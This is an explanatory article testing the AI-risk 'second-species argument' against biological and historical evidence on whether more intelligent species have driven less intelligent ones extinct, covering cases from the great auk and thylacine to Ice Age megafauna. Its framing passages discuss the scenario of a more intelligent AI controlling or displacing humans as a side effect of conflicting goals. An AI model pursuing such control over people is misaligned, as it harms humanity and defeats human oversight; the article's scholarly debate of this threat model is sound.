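# Has a more intelligent species ever wiped out a less intelligent one? The evidence from nature and history

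## The claim, its opposite and what would count as a case

A species is extinct when no member is left alive anywhere. Climate shifts, volcanic eruptions, new diseases and other species have caused extinctions throughout the history of life. Humans are the most conspicuous species to have done this. Large animals vanished from one region after another while modern humans spread across the globe over thousands of years, and many smaller animals have vanished since. Because humans are also, by any usual measure, the most intelligent animals alive, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a precedent. Their "second-species argument" is that humans control other species because of superior intelligence, so more intelligent AI could come to control humans. Critics reply that the precedent is weak, applies only to humans, or has little to do with intelligence. Much of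 the dispute is about facts of biology and history that readers can check.

MIT professor Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against unsafe AI, has made the claim repeatedly. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), he wrote that people wiped out the West African black rhino because they were the more intelligent species and had other plans for its habitat and horns, not because they hated it. In a radio interview, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he pointed to the zoo, where "the smarter species put the less smart one in the cages", and said that things went badly for the Neanderthals because modern humans were smarter. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) reported that by October 2026 he was contrasting horses, which people keep because they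 are useful or likeable, with ants, which people destroy when they get in the way.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the opposite claim in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023). They accept that some species have caused the extinction of less intelligent ones and that the usual examples are human, but add in brackets, "We are, in fact, unaware of any nonhuman example." They also deny that intelligence decides such events. Their counterexample is the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, when the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, presumably including many that were more intelligent than plants. The example shows that a species can wipe out others without any intelligence, but it leaves open whether intelligence mattered in the extinctions humans caused.

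Both sides accept that humans have wiped out less intelligent species. They disagree about whether other animals have done the same, and about the cause. Some people go further and claim that nobody has documented a single case.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has said that less intelligent beings hardly ever control more intelligent ones. A 2025 article in Information Age gives two exceptions: babies, who control their parents, and US presidents, who are not smarter than every citizen. Hinton's claim is set aside here because it concerns control, and a species can be controlled without being wiped out. Horses have lived under human control for thousands of years, and there are tens of millions of them.

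### Five readings of "it has never happened"

The denial can mean at least five different things, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

- No species has ever done it. A single sound case refutes this, and the case may be a human one.
- No nonhuman species has done it. Only evidence about other animals bears on this reading, which is the one in Noema.
- No species has done it deliberately. Here the evidence has to show what the killers meant to do, and outside human history such evidence barely exists.
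- No species has done it because of its intelligence. The extinction itself may be beyond doubt and this reading can still be right, if sheer numbers or an imported disease did the work.
- No species has done it to beings close to its own level. The candidates are other hominins (members of the human branch of the apes after its split from the chimpanzee branch, such as Neanderthals) and, more loosely, human groups that other human groups destroyed.

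The nonhuman reading is ambiguous about introduced species, meaning those that people carried to places where they did not live before. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) counts them as one driver in 261 of 782 animal extinctions, and many of the killers were rats and cats. If all that matters is which animal did the killing, a bird species that died out because of ship rats is a nonhuman case, provided that the rats were also more intelligent than the birds, and the remark in Noema looks doubtful. The same extinction doesn't count if the killer must have arrived by its own efforts. Richards and colleagues do not say which they have in mind.

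The size of the gap in intelligence may also matter. *A response to Richards et al*, by a student at Dartmouth College, largely grants the point about nonhuman animals and explains it by arguing that differences in intelligence between other animals are usually too small to outweigh their other strengths, whereas the human lead is enormous. The student guesses that people only 5%, 100% or even 500% more intelligent than rhinos could not have pushed them towards extinction. No existing scale gives those percentages a meaning, but the underlying idea can be checked. If it is right, cases should be common where the gap is wide and rare where it is narrow.

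Tegmark's examples illustrate a pattern but don't measure how often it occurs. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* takes the softer sceptical position that agents with conflicting goals, across species and among human groups, have frequently settled into arrangements short of catastrophe. That can be true even if the list of extinctions is very long. To show that more intelligent species "often" or "usually" wipe out others, one has to count the encounters that both sides survived, which lists of victims omit.

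### What a case needs

A sound case must meet four requirements: one species was more intelligent than the other, it caused the loss, the loss was complete, and the record is good enough for an outsider to check the first three. Tegmark's rhino is a useful example to test against these requirements.

The western black rhino meets the tests of intelligence and cause, since poachers killed the animals for their horns, but it fails on completeness. According to BBC's *Western black rhino declared extinct* (2011), it was a subspecies, *Diceros bicornis longipes*, and other black rhinos are still alive. The California grizzly, which the Dartmouth student offers as an extinct species, also fails, because it was a population of the brown bear, which survives elsewhere. Ordinary usage encourages this mistake. *The epistemological implications of species extinction* (2025) cites the strict definition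 of extinction, the death of the last member, but also applies the word to a group or population that has gone from its natural environment. "Local extinction" is the better term for that. Tegmark also writes that people have "killed off" 83% of wild mammals, but the figure is an estimate of lost living mass, so it measures decline. Some of the best-known examples are therefore not valid cases, but the denial is still false, because people have wiped out whole species too.

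The rhino's extinction is about as well documented as extinctions get, yet it still took years to confirm. According to Save the Rhino's *Western black rhino declared extinct in 2011*, the last reported sightings were in 2003, and in 2006 specialists recommended listing it as extinct. The Red List, the main international catalogue of threatened species, then waited its customary five years in case an animal turned up. For a small nocturnal desert animal, the last sighting and the last death may be decades apart.

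That gap matters for showing cause, as a recent dispute over Australian mammals shows. Most conservation biologists blame introduced cats and red foxes for many of the country's extinctions. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, objected that this rests on expert opinion. Their minimum requirement was that the predator had arrived before the prey disappeared. They compared arrival dates with the last records of 164 populations and could not confirm that order for 43.6% of the losses blamed on foxes and 19.6% of those blamed on cats. They also wanted studies that track both predator and prey numbers at more than one site, include a control or spatial comparison, and account for a confounder (a third factor, such as drought, that varies with both the supposed cause and the effect). For most of the threatened species, they found no such studies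 that supported blaming foxes or cats.

Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, accepted the demand about timing but rejected the way their opponents had applied it. Few collectors visited the Australian interior, so a last museum record is a poor guide to when a species died out, and Aboriginal witnesses often remembered animals from long after that date. When they reanalysed the same data, last records fell on average 41 years after cats arrived, and for every extinct species in the set the central estimate was later than the cats' arrival. For foxes the average was 4 years, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. They also explained that simple correlations mislead because predators and prey both multiply after rain, and because the most vulnerable prey have already gone and so cannot respond when predators are removed.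 Their most persuasive evidence is closer to an experiment. When conservationists release vulnerable mammals at sites free of cats and foxes, the animals usually establish themselves, while releases at unprotected sites fail.

Woinarski and colleagues make the stronger argument, at least about cats. Wallach and Lundgren's standard is still reasonable for other cases, provided it doesn't require a sole cause. Extinctions usually have several causes, so that requirement would exclude nearly all of them. A fairer test is whether the lost species would have survived, or lasted much longer, without the other species.

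An extinction should count as a case whether or not anyone intended it. A poacher means to kill each rhino but may never think about the species, or may even hope it survives so that the horn trade can continue. Tegmark's argument does not require malice, since he expects extinction as a side effect of conflicting goals. Evidence that nobody meant to end a species therefore does not refute him. Such evidence does bear on a different claim, that intelligent beings want to dominate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejected that claim in an interview with TIME, saying that being intelligent and wanting to take over do not go together. One can agree with him and still conclude that the people who killed the rhinos caused their loss.

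### How researchers estimate animal intelligence

The remaining requirement is that one side be more intelligent, but measurements of intelligence are poor. Its definition is disputed even for people and machines. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) lists several definitions: a general factor behind scores on different mental tests, the capacity to reach goals in many environments, and efficiency in picking up new skills. Klotz prefers to treat intelligence as a judgement about how a creature copes with a particular situation, which would make "smarter than a rhino" incomplete without saying at what. For comparing species, a workable definition is the ability to solve new problems and learn across many situations. Researchers mostly infer this ability in three ways.

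Problem-solving tests come closest to the definition. An animal faces a latched box with food inside, or a rule that reverses halfway through, and the experimenter records whether and how fast it succeeds. Failure is hard to interpret because the animal may be frightened, clumsy or not hungry. Elephants did poorly at using a stick to reach food, probably because holding a stick in the trunk interferes with smell and touch. But when researchers at the National Zoo in Washington gave a young elephant a sturdy plastic cube, it rolled the cube under the food and stood on it. These tests also can't be used on extinct species.

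Relative brain size, the size of a brain compared with that expected for an animal of the same body size, is available for extinct animals too, because a skull preserves the volume of the brain. One common version for mammals is the encephalisation quotient:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams.

A person with a brain of 1,350 grams and a body of 65 kilograms scores about 7, and an average mammal scores 1. The exponent accounts for brains growing more slowly than bodies as animals get larger. But the ratio falls if an animal gets fatter. Small capuchin monkeys also outscore gorillas, although great apes tend to do better on problem-solving tests.

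Neuron counts avoid some of this, since brains of equal size can hold very different numbers of cells. Crows and parrots have such tightly packed neurons that some have as many in the forebrain as a monkey with a much larger brain. Counting neurons requires brain tissue, which fossils lack. The total can also mislead. An elephant has roughly three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement.

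These weaknesses hardly matter when comparing a human with a rhino, but they matter a lot when comparing a cat with a bandicoot, or two kinds of human. All of these measures also describe individuals. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, raises the objection that human dominance may come from storing and passing on knowledge through culture, which cannot be measured from a skull. The group also notes that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense.

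### How one species ends another, and why it rarely does

Richards and colleagues name three routes by which one species can wipe out another: competition for resources, hunting, and changes to climate or habitat. Disease is a fourth. Some routes are much more dangerous than others. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that introduced predators are much more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (2016) found no conclusive case of introduced plants alone driving a native plant extinct, though they are listed among the causes for five extinct species. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (2012) ranks predation on adults, eggs and chicks as the main way introduced species have driven native birds extinct since 1500. The routes can also combine, as in Hawaii, where foraging pigs alter the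 habitat in ways that let introduced mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes carry avian malaria and pox to the native birds.

Yet extinction is rare, even though predators eat other animals all the time. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay by an AI researcher on past disasters, puts the average at about one extinction per species per million years. It gives two reasons why predators seldom drive their prey extinct. Prey evolve defences, and more dangerous predators put them under stronger pressure to do so. And when prey become scarce, predators starve, which lets the surviving prey recover.

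The standard textbook model of predators and prey, due to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, makes the second reason precise. Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = eaNP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey when nothing hunts them, a is the share of the prey that one predator kills in a year, e is the number of new predators that each kill supports, and m is the predators' death rate. The prey decline only while the number of predators, P, is above r/a, and the predators decline whenever the number of prey, N, is below m/(ea). So once predators have reduced the prey below m/(ea), their own numbers fall, and when P drops below r/a the prey recover.

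Suppose wary prey grow by 20% a year and each predator kills 1% of them. It takes more than 20 predators to make the prey decline. Now suppose the prey are naive, meaning they have no evolved or learned defence because they never lived alongside such a hunter, so each predator kills 4%. Six predators are then enough, but they starve as the prey run out unless they have something else to eat. If other food keeps ten predators alive however rare this prey becomes, the naive population shrinks at a rate of 20% a year and falls from 10,000 animals to one in about 46 years. The same ten predators could not reduce the wary population. Real prey do somewhat better than this, since the last few are hard to find and some live where the hunter cannot reach.

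*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* identifies these two conditions: prey that have not adapted to the predator, and a predator that feeds on several species. Island animals meet the first condition most often, as they have seldom encountered a mammalian predator, and they have nowhere to flee. Pathogens face a similar limit, because a disease that kills most of its hosts has trouble spreading. The exceptions are mostly diseases that can survive long outside a host, or that persist in a common species and spill over into a rarer one.

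Humans met both conditions in much of the world. They arrived in places where the animals had never encountered people, and they could live on plants or other game while a particular species disappeared. The essay adds coordinated hunting and tools, which made people unusually efficient killers. Intelligence plausibly helped with all of this, but neither condition requires intelligence. The brown tree snake, which reached Guam after the Second World War, found birds with no experience of such a predator and could live on lizards as the birds ran out.

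## Written records: extinctions caused by people since 1500

From about 1500, sailors, traders and colonists recorded much of what they killed. Historians can use their logs, later bounty accounts and dated museum specimens to trace a few species almost to the last animal. This evidence is enough to test the claims above that no species has ever wiped out another and that none has done so deliberately. Humans are the more intelligent species in every case here, so the open questions are what caused each extinction and whether anybody wanted it.

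### How many species

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) included 951 species extinct since 1500 after its July 2026 update, 806 animals and 145 plants. These figures come from *A Portrait of Extinction*, a profile made with redlist, a software package that downloads the IUCN's data. Among animals, snails and slugs have lost the most species (267), followed by birds (164). Mammals have lost 96.

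Many of these species lived in a single lake, spring or valley and died out when people drained it, dammed it or built on it. They were never worth hunting. Parreys' thermal snail lived only in Lake Pețea in Romania. Warm springs fed the lake until people pumped out too much groundwater, though they had no wish to harm the snail. The lake dried up almost completely in 2014, and the last captive snail died in June 2016, according to Artensterben's *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (2026). Few extinctions have such an exact date or such an obvious human cause.

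The total lags well behind actual extinctions. The July update added 15 animals, most of which had been gone for decades. Six were Australian marsupials, none of which has been collected since 1965. One of the six, the little bettong, had no scientific name until 2025. The IUCN also occasionally removes a species, as it did in the same update with a Californian fly that was found alive in 2023. According to redlist, 160 of the 164 birds received their current listing in the 2020s because specialists had just reviewed the whole group, so a jump in the total doesn't mean a jump in extinctions. The total also depends on whether subspecies are counted. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* reports 279 birds lost or possibly lost since 1500, but 138 of those were subspecies, as was Tegmark's rhino.

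A bigger gap comes from species that died out before anyone described them. Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023) estimated this gap for birds in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*. They modelled the number of extinct species found as fossils on 69 groups of islands, using features of the islands and the amount of research done there. They then calculated how many would have been found if researchers had studied every group as thoroughly as New Zealand. They estimated that 1,430 bird species (range 1,327 to 1,544) died out over roughly the past 126,000 years, about one in nine of all the bird species that existed in that period. Researchers have found no trace of 788 of the lost species, more than half. Observers recorded only 218 to 230 of the losses after 1500, even counting "possibly extinct" species.

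The estimate is probably low, because Cooke and colleagues assumed that no undiscovered species had died out on the continents or since written records began. They think people contributed to nearly all of the losses, which is plausible because the losses cluster around the arrival of settlers. But nobody can check why an undiscovered bird species died out. The worst period, around 1300, also came before the written records, as people settled Hawaii, New Zealand and other islands in the eastern Pacific. The later, smaller set of named species is better evidence because outsiders can check it.

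### The sea cow, the great auk and the dodo

Steller's sea cow was an enormous, slow relative of the dugong that grazed on kelp in the North Pacific. By the eighteenth century it survived only around the uninhabited Commander Islands, east of Kamchatka. A Russian expedition under Vitus Bering was shipwrecked there in 1741, and its naturalist, Georg Steller, described the animal. Fur hunters began arriving in 1743 to kill sea otters. Many crews spent the winter there and ate sea cows, which were extinct by 1768.

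Turvey and Risley (2006), in *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, tested whether hunting alone could explain the extinction by comparing the hunters' catch with the number of deaths the population could replace. They used the breeding rate of dugongs and took the catch from records of the Russian voyages. They concluded that the hunters killed sea cows at more than seven times the sustainable rate and wasted much of the meat. Black (2010), in *Sea Otters, Hunters, and Steller's Sea Cows*, gives the figures behind this estimate. A population of 1,500 could have replaced about 17 deaths a year, and the crews killed about 123. At that rate, 1,500 sea cows would have lasted only until 1756, so Turvey and Risley inferred that the initial population was closer to 2,900.

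Those figures are less certain than they appear. The catch estimate comes from the nineteenth-century naturalist Leonhard Stejneger, who based it on how many crews had wintered on the islands and how much meat they must have needed. He called his own records "very defective". Black accepts that hunting was the main cause but doubts that anyone can verify the totals.

Another explanation is that the sea cows starved because hunters killed the sea otters. Otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, so removing the otters can strip the sea bed of the kelp that sea cows ate. Estes, Burdin and Doak (2016), in *Sea otters, kelp forests, and the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, argued that this alone would probably have finished the species. Hunters reported taking 8,226 otters from the Commander Islands, only 25 of them after 1753. To estimate the effect on the kelp, the researchers looked at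 the nearby Aleutian Islands, where otter numbers collapsed in the 1990s, probably because killer whales were eating them. Kelp there became ten times sparser within five to eight years. At that rate, the Commander Islands would have lost their kelp around 1750. When the researchers simulated 1,500 sea cows starving at the rates seen in dugongs that had lost their food, an average of one was left by 1768.

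Turvey and Risley had judged the kelp explanation unlikely. Estes and colleagues replied that nobody can show how many sea cows the hunters killed, though they agree that hunting happened and may have been largely responsible. Their own case depends on a kelp collapse that nobody observed. The dispute is hard to settle, but it doesn't affect the verdict on the first denial, because the same fur hunters are responsible either way. The hunters didn't mean to wipe out the species, and the Natural History Museum's *Steller's sea cow* calls the animal an "incidental victim" of the fur trade. Like a predator with other food, crews kept coming however rare the sea cows became, because otter pelts paid for the voyages.

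A more serious challenge is that the species may have been dying out anyway. *Steller's sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct before the arrival of Paleolithic humans* reports that the last population had about as little genetic diversity as the last woolly mammoths on Wrangel Island. But *Steller's sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context* (Campos and colleagues, 2022) points out that deep channels had always cut off the Commander Islands from other sea cow habitat. An isolated population can have low diversity for a very long time without being in decline. Even if the species had been declining for thousands of years, it disappeared from its last refuge within 27 years of people finding it. The test proposed earlier was whether a species would have lasted much longer without the other one, and the sea cow is a sound case by that test.

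The evidence is better for the great auk, a large flightless seabird of the North Atlantic. People had eaten it since prehistoric times, but intensive killing began around 1500, when European fishing fleets reached Newfoundland. The killing grew worse in the late eighteenth century, when hunters began supplying the feather trade. In *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019) tested whether the species was already declining before the intensive killing began. They sequenced mitochondrial DNA, which passes down the female line, from 41 birds that had lived between about 15,000 and 170 years ago. They found no sign that the auks had lost genetic variety or broken up into separate groups, as a species in long decline usually does.

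The team then simulated hunting, optimistically assuming that every adult bred successfully every year. A population of 2 million could withstand losing 180,000 birds a year. When hunters took 210,000 birds and about 26,000 eggs a year, the species died out within 350 years in every run. When the team used the death rates of the razorbill, the great auk's closest living relative, the limit fell to about 40,000 birds a year. Real catches could easily have been that large. Between 300 and 400 ships visited the Newfoundland grounds each year, and two vessels once killed about 1,000 auks in half an hour. If 400 ships had each spent half an hour a year killing auks at that rate, they would have killed 200,000.

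Thomas and colleagues say this shows that hunting could have been enough to cause the extinction, not that it acted alone. Mitochondrial DNA would also miss a fast decline just before the end. The simulation unrealistically assumes that hunters kill the same number of birds every year, however few are left. Real hunters would normally catch fewer as the birds became scarce. But the auk's scarcity eventually made matters worse, because museums and private collectors wanted specimens of a vanishing bird, which raised the reward for killing the last few. Men collecting for a museum killed the last reliably recorded pair in June 1844 on Eldey, an island off Iceland.

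The dodo is the most famous of the three, and how it died out is the least certain. Dutch sailors reached Mauritius in 1598 and found a large flightless pigeon that had no fear of them. The last widely accepted sighting was in 1662. Roberts and Solow (2003), in *When did the dodo become extinct?*, used the spacing of the final sightings to estimate that the bird survived until about 1690. Sailors ate dodos, but there were never many people on the island in those years, and most of the forest was still standing. Archaeologists found no dodo bones in late seventeenth-century food waste at the Dutch fort. Most specialists therefore put much of the blame on the pigs, monkeys and rats that came with the ships, which could eat eggs and chicks in nests on the ground. Nobody recorded how many eggs and chicks each species ate. People caused the extinction, since they brought the animals, but the share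 due to hunting is unknown.

### Animals that people wanted gone

In these three cases the killers wanted meat, feathers, fur or a specimen. Three other well-recorded extinctions began with farmers who saw the animals as pests and wanted fewer of them or none.

The Guadalupe caracara was a brown scavenging falcon that lived only on Guadalupe, a Mexican island in the Pacific about 240 kilometres from the mainland. Goat herders believed it killed young goats, and shot and poisoned it throughout the later nineteenth century. On 1 December 1900 the collector Rollo Beck saw eleven of the birds and shot nine. He assumed the species was common because the birds were tame. No sighting has been confirmed since.

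Writers often cite the caracara as the clearest case of a species that people exterminated on purpose. The herders probably did want every one of the birds dead, but no record shows that they thought about the species as a whole or knew that it lived nowhere else. For them this was pest control on one island, but the island was the bird's entire range, so eliminating it there meant extinction. The man who may have shot the last of them didn't want to end the species and didn't know he was doing so.

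The people who killed off the Falkland Islands wolf had better warning. It was the islands' only native land mammal, and so tame that men could lure it with meat in one hand and stab it with a knife in the other. Charles Darwin, who visited in 1833 and 1834, predicted in print that it would soon be "classed with the dodo" once settlers had moved in. Fur traders killed large numbers, and then sheep farmers laid poison to protect their flocks. The last known wolf died in 1876. Nobody has proposed a serious alternative to human killing as the cause, so this attribution is about as secure as any. The islands were small and Darwin's forecast had been public for nearly forty years, so anyone who had read it and kept laying poison was accepting the extinction, whether or not that was their aim.

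For most of a century, hunters in Tasmania could collect a bounty for killing a thylacine, a striped marsupial predator about the size of a large dog. A private wool company offered bounties from 1830. The colonial government added its own in 1888, at £1 for each adult and ten shillings for each juvenile, and by 1909 it had paid bounties on 2,184 animals. The population collapsed in the first decade of the twentieth century. The last captive thylacine died in a Hobart zoo on 7 September 1936, 59 days after the government gave the species legal protection.

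That late protection is evidence that the bounty was not a plan for total extinction. The scheme was meant to protect sheep, and many farmers would have been glad to see the last thylacine go, but the state had officially reversed its position by the end. The causes were also more mixed than in the Falklands. Settlers cleared land, killed the thylacine's prey and brought dogs, and some contemporaries reported a disease. *No need for disease* (Prowse and colleagues, 2013) simulated the population and found that bounty hunting, together with the loss of prey and habitat, could have caused the extinction without an epidemic. Europeans were responsible for the extinction on nearly any account, and bounty hunting was a major cause.

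Whether these cases refute the claim that no species has ever deliberately wiped out another depends on what counts as deliberate. If it is enough that people tried to kill every member of a population that turned out to be the whole species, the caracara refutes the claim and the wolf very likely does too. If people must have knowingly set out to eliminate a whole species, none of the three cases is a clear example.

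### Planned eradication

The smallpox and rinderpest viruses are clear examples of organisms that people wiped out deliberately. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox, which was still killing large numbers of people every year. Teams looked for every outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, so that the virus had nobody left to infect. This could work because smallpox had no animal host and survivors were immune. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. Veterinary services eliminated rinderpest, which had devastated cattle herds in Africa, Europe and Asia, and international agencies declared it eradicated in 2011.

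The stated aim of both campaigns was to eliminate a virus worldwide, so they show that humans have deliberately tried to eliminate another kind of organism everywhere. On a strict definition neither virus is extinct, because people ended both in nature but governments chose to keep samples in secure laboratories. The cases add little to a comparison of intelligence, because viruses have none and the word "species" applies more loosely to them than to animals.

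The next species that people deliberately eradicate may be an animal, the Guinea worm. People swallow this parasite in dirty water, and it later emerges through the skin. It infected about 3.5 million people a year in the mid-1980s. Since then health workers have filtered water, treated ponds and kept patients away from wells, and by the mid-2020s there were only a dozen or so human cases a year. The campaign aims to reduce cases to zero, which would make the worm extinct because it needs a host to breed. Eradication has taken longer because the worm also turned out to live in dogs.

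Genetic engineering could make such campaigns possible against animals that people cannot hunt down one by one, though nobody has yet wiped out a wild species this way. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from MIRI, a California research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, describes one method for mosquitoes. Scientists give males a gene that makes them father only sons. The sons inherit the gene and also father only sons, so females become scarcer with each generation until too few remain to sustain the population. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London tested a related technique on caged mosquitoes of the main African malaria species. They introduced mosquitoes carrying an altered gene that spreads through a population and makes females sterile, and the populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations.

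In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, published in *Science*, Kaebnick and colleagues (2025) asked whether people should ever deliberately wipe out a species. They considered the malaria mosquito, invasive rodents and the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. They concluded that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. The screwworm is the strongest candidate, because its victims suffer terribly and no gentler method has worked everywhere. By 2006 the United States and its neighbours had driven the fly south as far as Panama by releasing huge numbers of sterile males, but it has since spread back through Central America into Mexico. The case for wiping out the rodents is much weaker, since they do most of their damage on islands where they aren't native, and removing them there would be enough.

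The herders on Guadalupe and the crews in the Commander Islands had no such debate about whether a species should exist. People who do consider the question mostly hesitate. So far, nearly all the animal species that humans have wiped out were lost to people who weren't trying to destroy them, or who were thinking only about their own land.

### Failed attempts and the Emu War

The best-known failed attempt to get rid of an animal is the Emu War of 1932. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, brought it into the debate about AI in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). In his "Argument From Emus", he argues that less intelligent creatures can thwart groups of humans with all their technology. As he tells it, Australia sent army units with machine guns mounted on trucks to massacre the emus, but the birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won.

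After about 20,000 emus moved into the wheat fields around Campion in Western Australia, the army sent an officer, Major Meredith, and two soldiers to shoot them with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The birds split into small groups and ran out of range. The men mounted a gun on a truck, but it couldn't keep up, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to aim. After about a month, with one interruption, Meredith reported 986 kills, with an average of ten rounds per kill.

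Three men with two guns failed to stop the emus, but they were trying to save one district's wheat, and nobody was trying to wipe out the species. After the government turned to bounties, hunters claimed 57,034 in six months of 1934, far more than the number of birds the soldiers had killed. Farmers later relied on long fences to keep emus away from crops. Emus are still common across Australia.

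MIRI replied to Cegłowski, without going into the history, that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party", because the more intelligent side keeps changing its methods. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. MIRI adds that people could probably design a disease to kill all rats if they weren't worried about the side effects, and that human dominance over other species is imperfect but grows as people learn more.

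The record supports part of this. The bounties after 1932 worked better than the machine guns, and conservation teams have now cleared rats from hundreds of islands, which nobody could have done a century ago. But rats as a species are doing very well, and the disease that would wipe them out is hypothetical. Animals also adapt, by evolving. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Within a few years milder strains were spreading and rabbits were becoming resistant, and their numbers recovered. Coyotes spread across most of North America during a century in which people shot, trapped and poisoned them in enormous numbers.

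These survivors differed from the victims mostly in how fast they bred and how much room they had. The sea cow and the great auk reproduced slowly, and the caracara and the Falkland wolf had nowhere else to live. Smaller forms of the emu lived on King Island and Kangaroo Island, off Australia's south coast, and hunters and settlers with far simpler weapons than Meredith's wiped them out in the early nineteenth century. Most taxonomists now treat those birds as subspecies, so they don't count as extinct species. They were much the same animal as the mainland emu, which people also hunted, and the difference was that they lived on islands.

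MIRI is therefore right that one failed cull is weak evidence about the long run, and Cegłowski is right that greater intelligence does not guarantee winning any particular contest. Neither point shows that the smarter side usually ends up exterminating the other. People have tried to get rid of pests for several thousand years, and they have cleared them from many places but hardly ever from the whole world.

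### Extinctions that people prevented

Humans have also saved species from extinction, often after nearly wiping them out. Hunters had killed the last wild Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, by the 1970s. Zoos and reserves bred the survivors in captivity and released their descendants, and more than 1,200 adults now live in the wild. Nitnaware's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* reports that the IUCN moved the species to Near Threatened, two steps below Endangered, in December 2026. In the same update, the IUCN estimated that sei whales had tripled, from about 15,000 adults in the mid-1970s to about 45,000, after most countries stopped hunting them. In Australia, the numbat, a small marsupial that eats termites, fell to about 300 animals in the late 1970s. It has since recovered to between 2,000 and 3,000, partly because of the control of cats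 and foxes, according to Artensterben.

Bolam and colleagues (2021) estimated in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* that conservation had saved 21 to 32 bird species and 7 to 16 mammal species since 1993. They asked specialists how likely each of the species closest to extinction would have been to die out without help. Over the same period, 15 bird and mammal species did die out, or very probably did. Without conservation, the number of extinctions would have been roughly three to four times as high.

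These are judgements about what would have happened without conservation, and most of the specialists who made them work in that field, so they may tend to give it too much credit. Even at the low end of the estimate, people saved more bird and mammal species than they lost in those years. People may not keep saving more species than they lose. Cooke and colleagues cite forecasts of 226 to 738 further bird extinctions over the next few hundred years, many among species whose habitat people have already destroyed.

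## Fossils and archaeology: the loss of large animals as humans spread

Most of the world's largest land animals died out in what biologists call the Late Quaternary extinctions. These happened during the last ice age and the millennia after it, while modern humans were spreading from Africa to the other continents and eventually to remote islands. The extinctions are by far the largest group of cases in which a more intelligent species wiped out less intelligent ones, if people caused them. Nobody left a written account, so researchers have to infer the cause from bones, tools, pollen and DNA. They still disagree about how much was due to people and how much to climate.

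### What disappeared, and when

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, counted 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000: three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros, two of wild cattle, the common hippopotamus and the giraffe. The 46 that died out included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Among mammals of 100 kg or more, 134 species were lost, 14 of which lived only on islands. Large predators died out too, including the last sabre-toothed cats.

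The losses varied widely. The shares in the table are rounded from a widely cited 2004 review by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, who counted genera (groups of closely related species). The dates come from Svenning and colleagues.

| Region | Share of large-mammal genera lost | When most losses happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | about a fifth | spread over a very long time |
| Eurasia | about a third | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by region |
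| North America | about 70% | from 20,000–15,000 years ago, with some survivors until 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| South America | about 80% | as in North America |
| Australia | nearly 90% | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |

Islands mostly lost their large animals later: Sardinia about 7,500 years ago, the Antilles 4,000, Madagascar 1,000 and New Zealand 600.

Many of the large species that survived became much rarer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the population histories of 139 living species from their genomes and found declines in 91% of them. It estimates that the total number of large animals has fallen by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years.

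### How researchers infer the cause

If people were responsible, the animals should have disappeared after people arrived, and at different times in different places. Svenning and colleagues report this pattern wherever no earlier hominins had lived, with every well-dated extinction there coming around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. But the dates are rough, because a species may have survived past its last known fossil, and people usually arrived before the date of the oldest known campsite. The same problem with last records affects the museum specimens in the dispute over Australian cats and foxes.

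The second clue is that the species lost were mostly large animals. Very few species of small mammals, plants and sea creatures died out in this period. Svenning and colleagues found no other episode in the past 66 million years that removed large animals so selectively. Hunting would affect large animals most, because they breed slowly and each one provides a lot of meat. A change in climate, by contrast, should have killed off many small species with narrow needs as well.

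The animals had also survived earlier swings in climate. Ice sheets had advanced and retreated many times over the previous million years, sometimes further than in the last cycle. Relatives of the elephant lived through all of those changes, continuously for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America, and then vanished from both. Svenning and colleagues treat this as one of their main arguments. It is a good one, because people were new to these animals and whatever killed them must have been new too.

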